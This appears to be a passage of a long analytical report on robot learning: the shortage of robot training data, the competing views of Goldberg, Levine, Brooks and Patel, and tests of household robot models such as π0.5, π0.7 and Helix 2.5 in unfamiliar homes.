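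The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) estimates that a person would need about 20,000 years to read the training data of a model trained on trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. He assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word. On the same assumptions, Goldberg's 1.2 billion hours would be 28 trillion tokens. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, compared his company's data with the datasets used for multimodal training and put the difference at a factor of 10 to 100, according to Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*.

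Nobody knows how much robot data would be enough. Developers trained language models on whatever was available on the internet, so the amount they used doesn't show how much data a robot needs to learn to fold a shirt. Robot foundation models also commonly start from a vision-language model, so they don't have to learn what a shirt is from robot data. But an hour of robot video may teach less than an hour of reading, since much of it shows slow movements, such as a gripper approaching a cup.

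### Fleets and human video

Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data. But more robots and operators can work at the same time, and companies already collect data far faster than the rate in his calculation. Scale AI, a data company, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. bedwards (2025) reports in *The Physical Intelligence Explosion* that GEN-0, a robot foundation model, was trained on 270,000 hours of data and that the collection was growing by 10,000 hours a week.

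If H is the number of hours needed and R is the number recorded per year, the wait is H/R years. With H at 1.2 billion, the answer ranges widely:

| Rate of collection | Years to reach 1.2 billion hours |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hours a year | 120,000 |
| 10,000 hours a week | 2,300 |
| 10,000 hours a week at first, doubling every year | 11 |
| 1,000 robots recording nonstop | 137 |
| 100,000 robots recording eight hours a day | 4 |

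The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a smaller target of 2 trillion tokens, the size of the dataset for the language model Llama 2, and adds other sources of data. A robot that records ten useful tokens a second would need about 6,300 years to collect that many. The author multiplies this by ten, because no robot does something worth recording every second, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 70 years. If each year of robot data can be supplemented with ten years of simulated data, and human video can then increase the total tenfold, the time falls to 0.7 years.

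The factor for simulation is more conservative than the ratio in the study it is based on, where ten real demonstrations per task supported 1,000 simulated ones. But the author multiplies the factors for simulation and human video, which is right only if robots learn different things from each. If the two overlap completely, the answer is 7 years. If the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, and neither source captures it well, the answer stays close to 70 years.

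The author guesses that running such a fleet for a year would cost about a billion dollars. If all 1,000 robots recorded nonstop, each hour of data would cost about $114, and Goldberg's 1.2 billion hours would cost about $137 billion. Cheaper equipment should lower the price. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, from the same blog, notes that a mobile kit with four arms, based on a design called ALOHA, costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to. People can also record data with a hand-held gripper and no robot.

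Human video is even cheaper. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies. Understanding AI says the offer may be a gimmick. Goldberg puts the video on YouTube at about 35,000 years, but he estimates that only millions of hours of it show people handling objects (a million hours is about 114 years). He also doubts the value of this video, because it is very hard to recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from a flat image.

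### Putting robots to work first

Goldberg would rather collect data from robots that are already working for paying customers. He proposes that companies pick a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, and use conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough to sell. The robot records data as it works, and the company uses the recordings to improve the next version and help it learn similar tasks.

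Goldberg uses "conventional engineering" to mean methods that divide a problem into modules, each based on geometry or physics, which engineers can test and replace separately. One module might calculate the joint angles that bring a gripper to a given point. Since this knowledge is built into the robot, the environment engineering in Goldberg's plan consists mainly of choosing the robot's job.

Goldberg's main example is his own company, Ambi Robotics. Its package-sorting machines became worth buying once they could pick up more than 90% of packages. They have since sorted over 100 million packages, which produced 22 years of data in four years. Ambi trained a new model on just 1% of this data, and Goldberg says it picks more accurately than the old one, which had learned in simulation.

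Ambi collects 5.5 years of data per year, so it would need about 22,000 years to close Goldberg's gap alone, and its recordings all show packages. The plan therefore depends on how easily robots trained for one job can be adapted to the next. The old recordings helped with Ambi's second product, which stacks packages on pallets, but Ambi also had to build a new machine like a gantry crane and train it by RL in simulation. Goldberg also cites Waymo, which he says learned to merge on highways from the data its taxis collected. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones a year later suggests that related skills can still take a lot of extra work.

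A robot also has to be useful before it can collect data this way, and it may need a great deal of data to become useful. Deepak Pathak of Skild AI described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Goldberg's solution is conventional engineering, which works best for jobs that conventional machines can almost do already.

*Science Robotics* published *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) as a companion to the editorial. The article is based on a debate at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. The organisers had assigned the six speakers their sides, and Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, places all of them somewhere in the middle. The debate is therefore a better guide to the arguments than to how many roboticists hold each view.

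Daniela Rus of MIT argued that physics provides good models of controlled settings but that nobody can write equations for folding laundry. Her colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the demonstrations covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had previously programmed by hand, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. This is the data side's most relevant evidence because it suggests that practice at one task can help with another.

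On the opposing side, Aude Billard of EPFL argued that more data helps only if it contains something new, so scale alone is wasteful. Frank Park of Seoul National University warned that a system that handles more than 99 percent of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest. Both objections are strongest where the data are repetitive, since a robot that sorts a million more parcels may learn almost nothing about handling a wine glass.

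### Levine on substitutes for robot data

Levine agrees that robots should learn on the job but is more sceptical of the cheaper sources of training data. In *Sporks of AGI*, he compares simulation, human video and hand-held grippers to a spork, which is neither a good spoon nor a good fork. His argument is about what happens as models improve.

Substitutes for real robot data, such as simulations and videos of people, only partly match the robot's own experience. A simulator gets friction slightly wrong, and a person's hand differs from the robot's. A behaviour carries over only if it works in both settings and the model treats the two as alike. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so it may learn a behaviour for the videos but none for the robot. Engineers can hide the difference, for instance by masking the hand in every image, but this also removes information the model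 could have used to generalise. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement a broad base of real robot data but can't replace it.

He reports that readers who found the argument obvious split about evenly between thinking it obviously right and obviously wrong. One reader objected that saying the best training is the real thing is nearly a tautology, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players, for example, do most of their learning in drills before they face strong opponents. Another reader asked what counts as real, since a robot trained by teleoperation learns to solve problems the way a person steering a robot would. This is a good objection because, although teleoperation uses the right body, the person still chooses every movement, so it too is partly a substitute for the robot's own experience.

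A third objection is that enough variety in simulation could make the difference harmless, as it did for OpenAI's hand. Understanding AI reports that the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 environments, and that the resulting model could put an apple on a plate with a real robot. The researchers left out cloth, food and tight insertions, where simulators are less accurate. Most experts interviewed for the article did not share the optimism about simulation.

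Recent training recipes fit Levine's conclusion fairly well. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* describes a model that learned first from 20,854 hours of human video, then from a small set of matched human and robot recordings, and finally from a handful of demonstrations per task. On a robot hand with 22 joints, its task success was 54% better than without the video. Roth reports that Xiaomi used 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, followed by 7,200 hours from robots in homes, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Both projects still relied on robot data.

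Levine's claim that the problem gets worse as models improve is harder to assess. To test it, someone would have to train models of increasing size on the same mixture of real and substitute data and see whether the larger ones gain less from the substitutes. Levine's company has a stake in the answer because it has paid for thousands of hours of real robot data.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks thinks that training humanoid robots largely on video of people at work won't give them dexterity, because video doesn't record what the hands feel, which he considers the most important information. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argues that humanoids need roughly human dexterity to work in unchanged workplaces, as their makers promise. Figure and Tesla planned to teach it largely with such video.

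A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025). When a jar lid starts to slip, a person feels it and tightens their grip, but a camera may show nothing until the lid has moved. Teleoperation is little better than a camera. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that operators using the usual equipment get no force feedback at the wrist, can do little with the fingers except open and close them, have no sense of touch, and achieve a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. Robots can handle towels and T-shirts within these limits. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

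Brooks also argues from the history of speech recognition. Although it is a famous success of learning from raw data, engineers usually process the microphone signal before the system learns from it. They cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods from decades of work on telephones. That work had established which parts of the signal a listener needs. TechCrunch's *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst* summarises his point that touch has no comparable tradition, so developers don't know what to record or how to represent it.

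The history of computer vision supports Brooks less well. Image networks take in a grid of pixels, which is close to what the camera's sensor produces. Brooks replies that engineers built some structure into the network, but that structure is a general design that doesn't draw on a century of research into what eyes need. Touch may require only good enough sensors and a lot of recordings.

Some developers have begun to collect such recordings. Amazon trained Vulcan with touch and force data, and Rus's laboratory records fingertip pressure while volunteers cook. Some data companies have workers wear gloves or exoskeletons that capture more than a camera can. These efforts weaken the claim that robots won't become dexterous, but they support Brooks's view that touch is needed.

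The improvement on the 22-joint hand shows that video can teach some finger control, although the robot still needed demonstrations of its own. Robots also learned to organise a box of pins through ENPIRE, which is evidence that they can do fine work on at least some narrow tasks. Brooks allows for this, since his complaint about videos of skilled robot hands is that the skill rarely extends beyond the task shown. A robot without touch sensors that learned many of Holson's tasks, mostly from video, would be evidence against him.

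### What teleoperation shows

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks the shortage of data is a symptom of something else. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, as part of a wider argument about language models, he calls robotics an algorithms problem rather than a hardware or data problem. His reasoning has four steps:

1. With very little training, people can do useful work by teleoperating existing robots.
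2. The robot's body must therefore be good enough for that work.
3. What the robot lacks when nobody is steering it is a learner like the human operator.
4. With such a learner, robotics would be largely solved, and developers wouldn't have to collect data in a thousand homes.

The claim about quick learning is true of some tasks. Operators fold laundry and open fridges through robots. But Goldberg describes teleoperation as a painstaking form of puppetry that takes a lot of skill and patience, and developers choose tasks that suit it. Useful work also has to be fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At those speeds, a robot that works 20 hours a day does what a person does in two to seven hours. That might be profitable if the robot works alone, but usually not if someone has to steer it for all 20 hours.

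When a human operator completes a task by controlling a robot, this shows that the robot's body is sufficient for that task, provided the operator sees only what the robot's cameras see. Some operators stand beside the robot and watch it directly, so their success may partly come from seeing better than the robot can. Brooks also says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, a weakness that an afternoon of teleoperation wouldn't reveal.

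Teleoperation also helps show when Brooks is right about touch. If an operator can fold a shirt through the robot without any sense of touch, the robot doesn't need touch to fold a shirt. The operator may use memories of how cloth feels to interpret the picture, but a robot could in principle get that knowledge elsewhere. If skilled operators keep failing to fasten a button, better software alone probably won't fix the problem. Patel's argument covers the tasks operators can do without touch, and Brooks's covers much of the rest.

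Teleoperation is weaker evidence about the learner than about the body, because the operator is not a beginner. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of practice at seeing, moving and handling things before an hour of training at the controls. The operator's success is therefore evidence of what a human-like learner with human-like experience can do. A newborn at the same controls would achieve nothing. Teleoperation alone can't show whether robots lack the learning method or the experience.

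But the same number also counts against Goldberg's estimate. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are more than twice the 20-year-old's total, and 1.2 billion hours are about 10,000 times that total. If a person can become dexterous in 117,000 hours, the need for a billion comes from the way current models learn. People have advantages that the hour count leaves out. Evolution gave them a body and brain suited to handling objects, they feel what they touch, and they choose what to try next. A robot with a good learning method might still need years of practice, but its maker would pay for that practice only once and could then copy the result to every other robot.

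Patel is probably right that existing robots could do much more with better control. But his conclusion that data isn't the problem is too strong, because a very large and varied collection might make up for a poor learner over a wide range of household tasks. This approach would take much more human work, and the robot would still struggle with whatever the collection missed.

### What each view predicts

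| View | Data | Cost | Which tasks come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Comes mostly from robots at work | Customers pay for much of the collection | Warehouses, then factories, hospitals and homes |
| Levine | Real robot data as the base, with substitutes as a supplement | High at first, falling as working robots collect their own data | Any task at which a general model is good enough to put to use |
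| Brooks | Video will not be enough without touch and force | Better sensors and hands add to the bill | Tasks that need little force and only rough precision |
| Patel | Each new skill needs a lot, until a better learner arrives | Human work per task stays high, then drops sharply | Tasks that people can already do by teleoperation, at around the same time |

Goldberg's order depends on difficulty and on how serious a mistake would be. A warehouse can tolerate dropping several percent of its packages, but a dropped silicon wafer can cost tens of thousands of dollars and a dropped tray of hot soup can injure someone. Levine expects robots in homes much sooner. His median estimate for robots that can run a household entirely by themselves is 2030, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. Brooks expects the successful "humanoids" of 15 years from now to have wheels, several arms and specialised sensors.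 He also expects hardware prices to fall perhaps fourfold, far less than the price of computing has, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

The number of demonstrations a new task requires is more informative than further success in warehouses, which fits all four views. If that number falls steadily as the collections grow, Levine and Goldberg are right that data can build general skill, and the expense of the first million hours will look like a one-time investment. If the collections grow a hundredfold and each new task still takes hundreds of demonstrations, Patel's diagnosis becomes much more plausible. If the number falls for towels and dishes but not for buttons and jar lids, Brooks has identified the obstacle.

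## Robots in homes they have never seen

Much of the data in this dispute is used to train robot foundation models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Developers can run a held-out test of such a model by taking a robot into a home that no engineer has arranged and where nobody has recorded training data. The bed may stand against a wall, the drawers may stick, and the towels may be thicker than any the robot has handled. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation, rather than agility or dexterity, the biggest challenge in robotics.

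### From pictures and words to movements

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence built a model for household chores. The company started with a vision-language model, which could already tell a dish from a towel but had not been trained to move either. It then trained the model on robot recordings, converting the movements into tokens so that the model could predict the next movement the same way it predicts the next word.

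Producing tokens one at a time is too slow for controlling a robot, so in a second stage they added a smaller network, the action expert, which generates movements directly. It uses a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ω:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. The action expert receives the mixture x and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from pure noise and corrects it in ten small steps to produce a short sequence of movements. Starting from noise helps because there are usually several good ways to pick up a cup. A network that predicted the average of a grasp from the left and one from the right might miss the cup.

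π0.5 also splits each job into two decisions. Let o be what the robot senses, g the overall instruction, s a subtask in words and a the movements:

π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g)

The factor π(s | o, g) is the probability that the model picks a particular subtask, such as "pick up the plate", given the camera images and an order to clean the kitchen. The factor π(a | o, s) is the probability of particular movements given the images and that subtask. One network makes both decisions, but it can learn each from different data. Pictures from the web help it choose a sensible subtask, and recordings of other robots help with the movements.

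The robot has two arms with two-finger grippers, mounted on a wheeled base with a torso that moves up and down. The π0.5 model sets targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels 50 times a second, and no separate software plans a path or checks for collisions. The model works from camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, whereas Waymo's cars rely on a detailed map of the city.

The company had about 400 hours of recordings of this kind of robot doing housework in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The other sources included arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, laboratory robots doing jobs such as folding shirts and grinding coffee, and captioned pictures from the web. People labelled the subtasks in the robot recordings by hand. Expert users also guided the robot through chores by choosing each subtask in turn,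 which gave the model examples of good choices.

### How many homes a robot has to practise in

Black and colleagues tested whether practice in more homes helps a robot in a new home. They trained models on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The four chores were putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. They trained every model on the same number of distinct examples, so the variety of homes changed while the amount of practice did not.

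Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. On these chores, the model trained on data from 104 other locations did about as well as a control model that had trained on data from the test homes themselves. If that result holds more widely, a robot's maker can collect varied data once and stop preparing individual homes, whereas Waymo still has to prepare for individual cities.

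The model also needed data from outside the hundred homes. Models that Black and colleagues trained without the data from other robots and the web did much worse, even when they had been trained in the test homes. In a separate test of the full model, removing either the laboratory data or the recordings from fixed arms hurt performance significantly. Removing the web data made no clear difference to the four chores, but it did when the robot had to pick up a named object of a kind missing from its robot data. This makes sense if the model learns the meaning of words such as "spatula" from the web data and movements from the robot data.

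The scores measure roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%. The company ran the study of locations in mock rooms so that it could repeat the same test for every model. It also tried π0.5 in three real homes, with ten trials for each task, and reports consistent success at chores lasting two to five minutes. Three homes are too few to show how common difficult homes are. Even if the robot would fail in half of all homes, it would succeed in all three one time in eight.

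### π0.7 and the unfamiliar arm

A model that learns by imitating demonstrations tends to get worse when its training data includes slow and clumsy attempts, because it averages them with the skilled ones. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) makes both kinds useful by labelling each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and giving the model these labels along with the instruction. When operators run the robot, they can then request a fast attempt of the highest quality without mistakes.

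This made it possible to train on failures, earlier models' attempts and human video. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that without the quality labels, the model got worse when the team added lower-quality data, but with them it kept improving. People have to do the labelling, but only once for each recording, which can then help with many tasks.

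The team also gave π0.7 pictures to work toward, alongside the written instruction. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, so a second model draws what each camera should see once the step is complete. This model started as an image generator trained on web data, so it can draw scenes that are missing from the robot data. During training, the team left out parts of this extra information at random, so π0.7 can also work without them.

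The company tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial robot arms, for which it had collected no folding data. The arms folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder. The company says this matches the success rate of experienced human operators controlling the same arms to fold shirts for the first time.

The comparison with people tests general skill unusually directly, because neither π0.7 nor the operators had practised the task on those arms. It also sets a realistic standard, since the operators had to use the same grippers. But only the combination of arm and task was new, because the operators had steered other robots and π0.7 had learned folding from recordings of other robots. The test also covered only the operators' first attempts. An operator will probably improve after an afternoon of folding shirts with the arms, while π0.7 stays the same until its developers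 train it again.

### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence tested its robot on a less familiar task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*, when the robot was told only to do that, it opened the compartment, picked up the sweet potato and started to put it in, but stopped before finishing. It completed the task when the engineers gave it one instruction at a time. Ashwin Balakrishna, one of the researchers, said the success rate rose gradually as they reworded the instructions, with no new data and no change to the model.

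The company searched its training data for similar recordings and found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, as well as some data from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It described these episodes as "quite different" from the test. The Decoder looked at the DROID video and disagreed. The video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very similar in structure to putting in a sweet potato.

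The disagreement is partly about what "new" means. If π0.7 had learned the whole task from one recording, the test would show little more than memorisation. If it had combined "open", "pick up" and "place" from unrelated recordings, it could probably do the same with other appliances. Physical Intelligence concedes that the collection is so large that nobody can say for certain which tasks are truly new. It also argues that generalisation consists of recombining familiar parts, and that the source of a skill makes no practical difference.

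The Decoder is right that the recording weakens the claim, but simple replay can't explain the result. The DROID video shows a different robot arm, so the recorded movements wouldn't have worked on the robot in the test. And if π0.7 had stored the entire sequence in a usable form, it should not have needed coaching. Most plausibly, it had learned the individual actions, perhaps with a lot of help from the bottle video, but could not put them in order by itself.

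The difference also matters more in practice than the company allows. A robot that recombines skills will manage the next appliance, while one that depends on a close match will fail whenever the training data has none. The developers could find out which kind they have by deleting the air-fryer episodes and retraining, though that would be expensive. They could also test the robot on a newly built device with an unusual latch that no recording could contain.

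Coaching saves human work however the dispute ends. Someone has to work out the steps and find wording that the robot follows, but doesn't have to record hundreds of demonstrations. Ai and colleagues can then train the part of the model that chooses subtasks on the coaching sessions, so that the robot does the job without a coach. For a task made of familiar movements, this could cut the human work from days to about an hour. It won't help with a task that needs a movement the robot has never learned, because no instructions would produce that movement.

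### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

In September 2026, Figure, which made the humanoid in BMW's pilot, tested a household model, Helix 2.5, in more homes than the three Physical Intelligence used. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work in them without new training. The robot had to put scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and make a bed.

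Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour. According to Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, people film their everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras, and the company says it takes in about 35 minutes of new video every second. At that rate, about 50,000 hours a day, Index would match the length of GEN-0's whole training set in six days, though Index's recordings show people rather than robots. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes an earlier version of Helix that learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone.

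Figure then trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of Figure's write-up, the company collected no data in the 30 homes and did not adjust the model to any of them. It had set aside the test toys, towels and bedding, and used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none appeared in the training data for the three chores. The robot used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces the homes had.

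A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket, fold four towels and place them in a basket, or bring two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the top of the bed and smooth out the duvet. It had one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety.

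| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| One bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gives the total without Index as 9% in its text, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The difference is too small to matter.

The two columns show results for models with the same architecture, training settings, chore data and test conditions. One model started from random weights and the other from what it had learned on Index. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the evaluations as blind. With so many trials, chance can't explain the gap, so it is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot.

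Comparing Helix 2.5 with a model trained from random weights shows how much Index helps over no pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining. Few developers would now start a household robot from random weights. Helix 02, the previous version of Figure's model, started from a vision-language model, as did π0.5. Figure did compare Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 on one chore, which Helix 02 had practised in the place where it was later tested. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5, tested in unfamiliar homes, matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data for the chore. This resembles the finding for π0.5, where variety also made up for a lack of local practice.

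Chores like these also appear in Index. Figure says that no single test chore makes up more than 1.90% of it, which Infobae takes as ruling out that Index is full of towels and beds. But 1.90% of a huge collection is still a lot of video, at 19,000 hours for every million. A person who spends two minutes a day making a bed gets about 240 hours of practice in 20 years.

To measure how the benefit grows with more data, Figure also trained four models on parts of Index, the largest part eight times the size of the smallest, and tested how well each predicted movements in recordings it had not trained on. The error fell steadily with each doubling of the data. Figure used the models trained on the smaller parts to predict the error of the last model before training it, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change. It is therefore reasonable to expect that more data will give better predictions.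 The result doesn't show how many more beds the robot will make, because a steady fall in prediction error may not bring a steady rise in finished chores.

凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which staff scattered objects around a room and handed the robot a basket. The robot failed on its first attempt to grasp the last object, so it tried again from another angle. The whole job took about a minute and a half. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, which is well within Figure's limit of twelve but slow for a person.

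### A day of ten chores

Suppose a household gives its robot ten chores a day and each succeeds 56% of the time, independently of the others. On an average day the robot finishes 5.6 of them. The chance that it finishes all ten is

0.56¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about one day in 330. It finishes at least eight on about one day in nine. To get through all ten on half of all days, it would need a success rate of 93% per chore, and for nine days out of ten it would need 99%.

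These figures somewhat understate what the robot gets done, because a failed chore can still be partly finished. A robot that puts away 13 of 14 toys fails by Figure's rules, even though the room is much tidier. If each of the 14 toys has the same chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate for the whole job means about 94% per toy (0.94¹⁴ is about 0.4). The same reasoning gives about 89% per towel, and about 91% for each pillow and each side of the duvet. The toy chore has the lowest score in the table mainly because it involves more items.

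The effect of Index also looks much smaller when success is counted per toy. Without Index, the robot's 5% success rate on whole rooms corresponds to about 81% per toy. Index raises the whole-room rate to 40% and the per-toy rate to 94%. The per-toy gain is still a large improvement, because it cuts the number of missed toys by about two thirds.

The robot now misses about one toy in 16. To clear the whole room 99% of the time, it could miss only about one in 1,400, a success rate of about 99.93% per toy.

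Trying again would help. If attempts were independent, a robot with three attempts at every chore would finish about 91% of them. But some failures have causes that persist, such as a bed too close to the wall, and the robot would also have to notice that it had failed. If it doesn't, someone in the household has to check ten chores a day, and some people would rather do the chores themselves.

### New homes are not new tasks

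Figure calls its result zero-shot, meaning that the robot had no training on the particular homes or objects in the test, though it may already have learned to make a bed. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* makes the same distinction. A robot can face a new place, a new chore or a new body, and success with one doesn't imply success with the others.

| Test | Place | Chore | Robot | Published result |
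|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, real homes | New | Familiar | Familiar | Consistent success, scored by steps |
| π0.7, T-shirts | Laboratory | Familiar from other robots | New | 80% |
| π0.7, air fryer | Test kitchen | Mostly new | Familiar | Failed alone, succeeded with coaching |
| Helix 2.5 | New | Familiar | Familiar | 56% of whole chores |

The results show more progress with new homes than with new chores. Once the training is varied enough, an additional home seems to require little or no work from the developers of π0.5 and Helix 2.5, even if the robot often fails there. This is a real reduction in environment engineering. An additional chore still takes work, since Figure needed separate data and a separate version of the model for each of its three chores. Halving the data is a considerable saving, but a buyer can't tell from the ratio alone whether a fourth chore would take ten hours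 of recording or a thousand.

*Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), from the start-up Dream Labs, introduced Dream-1 in October as a model that controls robots it has never seen, in unfamiliar places and on unfamiliar tasks. It works with robots that have two arms and simple grippers. Customers connect their robot over the internet, at prices from $3 an hour, and don't need to record any demonstrations. The company's clips, from its own laboratory and from beta testers in cities including Paris, Seoul and Jakarta, show robots folding a box, hanging a mug on a hook, scooping cat litter and putting an egg in the empty place in a carton. One of the robots is the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot.

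If Dream-1 does these things reliably, it is the most general system in this group. But a clip shows only that the robot succeeded at least once, and the company labels its simulation clips "picked rollouts". It also plays its real-world clips at four or eight times normal speed, so 15 seconds at the faster speed show two minutes of work. As with the air fryer, it is unclear whether folding a shirt was a new task, because a model can be trained on a task with one robot and later perform it on another.

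Dream Labs has at least made the claim easy to check, since anyone with a suitable robot can pay for a few hours and count the failures. The company hopes its customers' robots will supply data for the next version, which is its answer to the chicken-and-egg problem Pathak described.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. A team at Stanford and Caltech used a general vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra, to direct a humanoid, with no robot foundation model in between. Astra receives the robot's visual input and memory, then chooses from a small library of ready-made skills, such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. If a skill fails, Astra receives the outcome and can choose again.

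In a kitchen that was new to the system and for which the team had done no training, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons of milk and juice. When asked for someone's medicine, it used stored images to find a bottle that was out of view. Astra broke vague requests into steps, as the human coach did in the air-fryer test, and evidently did this well enough for these two demonstrations.

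Such a robot can use only the skills in its library. Even if Astra can work out how to fold a towel, it can't make the robot fold one unless somebody has built a folding skill. Huh and colleagues thus reduced the human work needed to combine old skills in new ways, but adding a new skill takes about as much work as before. A system that combined Astra's planning with the broader movements of π0.7 or Dream-1 might need less human help than any of the three alone, but this hasn't been tried yet.

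### What outsiders can check

Most of the numbers for these robots come from the companies that make them. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had independently peer-reviewed Figure's results, and Clubic observes that each team uses its own test conditions and definition of success.

The definition can change a score a lot. By the reasoning above, a robot that gets 94% of toys into the basket would score about 94% if its developers counted steps, as Black and colleagues did, and about 40% if they counted finished rooms, as Figure did. A reader comparing those two scores might think they came from different robots, one more than twice as good as the other.

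For each household task, Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses the best autonomous robot available on the same four criteria: how reliably it works, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs, and whether the skill carries over to new places and objects. This is more informative than a single headline figure. Helix 2.5 does fairly well on new places and objects, but poorly on reliability and, at least with towels, on speed.

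Simulated benchmarks can test more directly for memorisation. Testers take a task that a robot does well, change one thing that a person would hardly notice, and rerun the task many times. They might move a cup, turn the camera slightly or say "place" instead of "put". If the robot reaches for the cup's old position, it has memorised a movement rather than learned the task. Testers can also leave the scene unchanged and name a different object. If the robot still picks up the usual one, it wasn't following the instruction in the original task either.

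Newer models do better than older ones in tests of this kind, but they are still sensitive to the wording of an instruction, the starting position of the arm's joints and anything that blocks a camera, all of which a person would cope with. The sensitivity to wording fits the air fryer example, where engineers helped the robot succeed more often by rephrasing its instructions. Ai and colleagues say that earlier models often struggled to carry out even instructions from their own training data without extra training for the task.

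These tests don't refute the results from real homes, because Figure's staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels differently each time, and a robot that replayed fixed movements would have failed. But the tests do suggest that part of the remaining 44% may come from small differences that Figure neither deliberately varied nor recorded. To find out, Figure would have to lend the robot to people who want it to fail and let them choose the homes.

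### A home robot with a person on call

The Norwegian-American company 1X is taking orders for a household humanoid, NEO. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the price as $20,000 for early buyers or $499 a month by subscription, with a $200 refundable deposit. The company planned to start delivering in the United States in 2026 and in other countries in 2027.

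1X says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy. For unfamiliar or overly complicated chores, owners can schedule an expert to supervise the robot remotely. Waymo's remote staff mostly answer single questions, but a NEO owner may need help with an entire chore.

The cost of that help depends on how often the robot needs it. Suppose a household asks for ten chores a day and the robot completes 56% of them, as Figure's did in its test, though 1X's robot may do better or worse. If an expert paid $20 an hour spends ten minutes on each of the other 4.4 chores, the help takes 22 hours a month and costs $440, which is nearly the whole subscription, before 1X has paid for the robot. At a 95% success rate, the help would cost about $50. These wages and times are invented, but they show why a company might limit the sessions or make owners book them in advance, and why it would want each session to teach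 the robot something.

Remote help also lets a stranger see into the home. Market Business News advises buyers to find out when an operator can connect, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings. For 1X, those recordings would be valuable training data from the kind of unprepared rooms that Physical Intelligence and Figure had to seek out. A company that depends on such data has a reason to record more than an owner might like.

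## Training environments for language models

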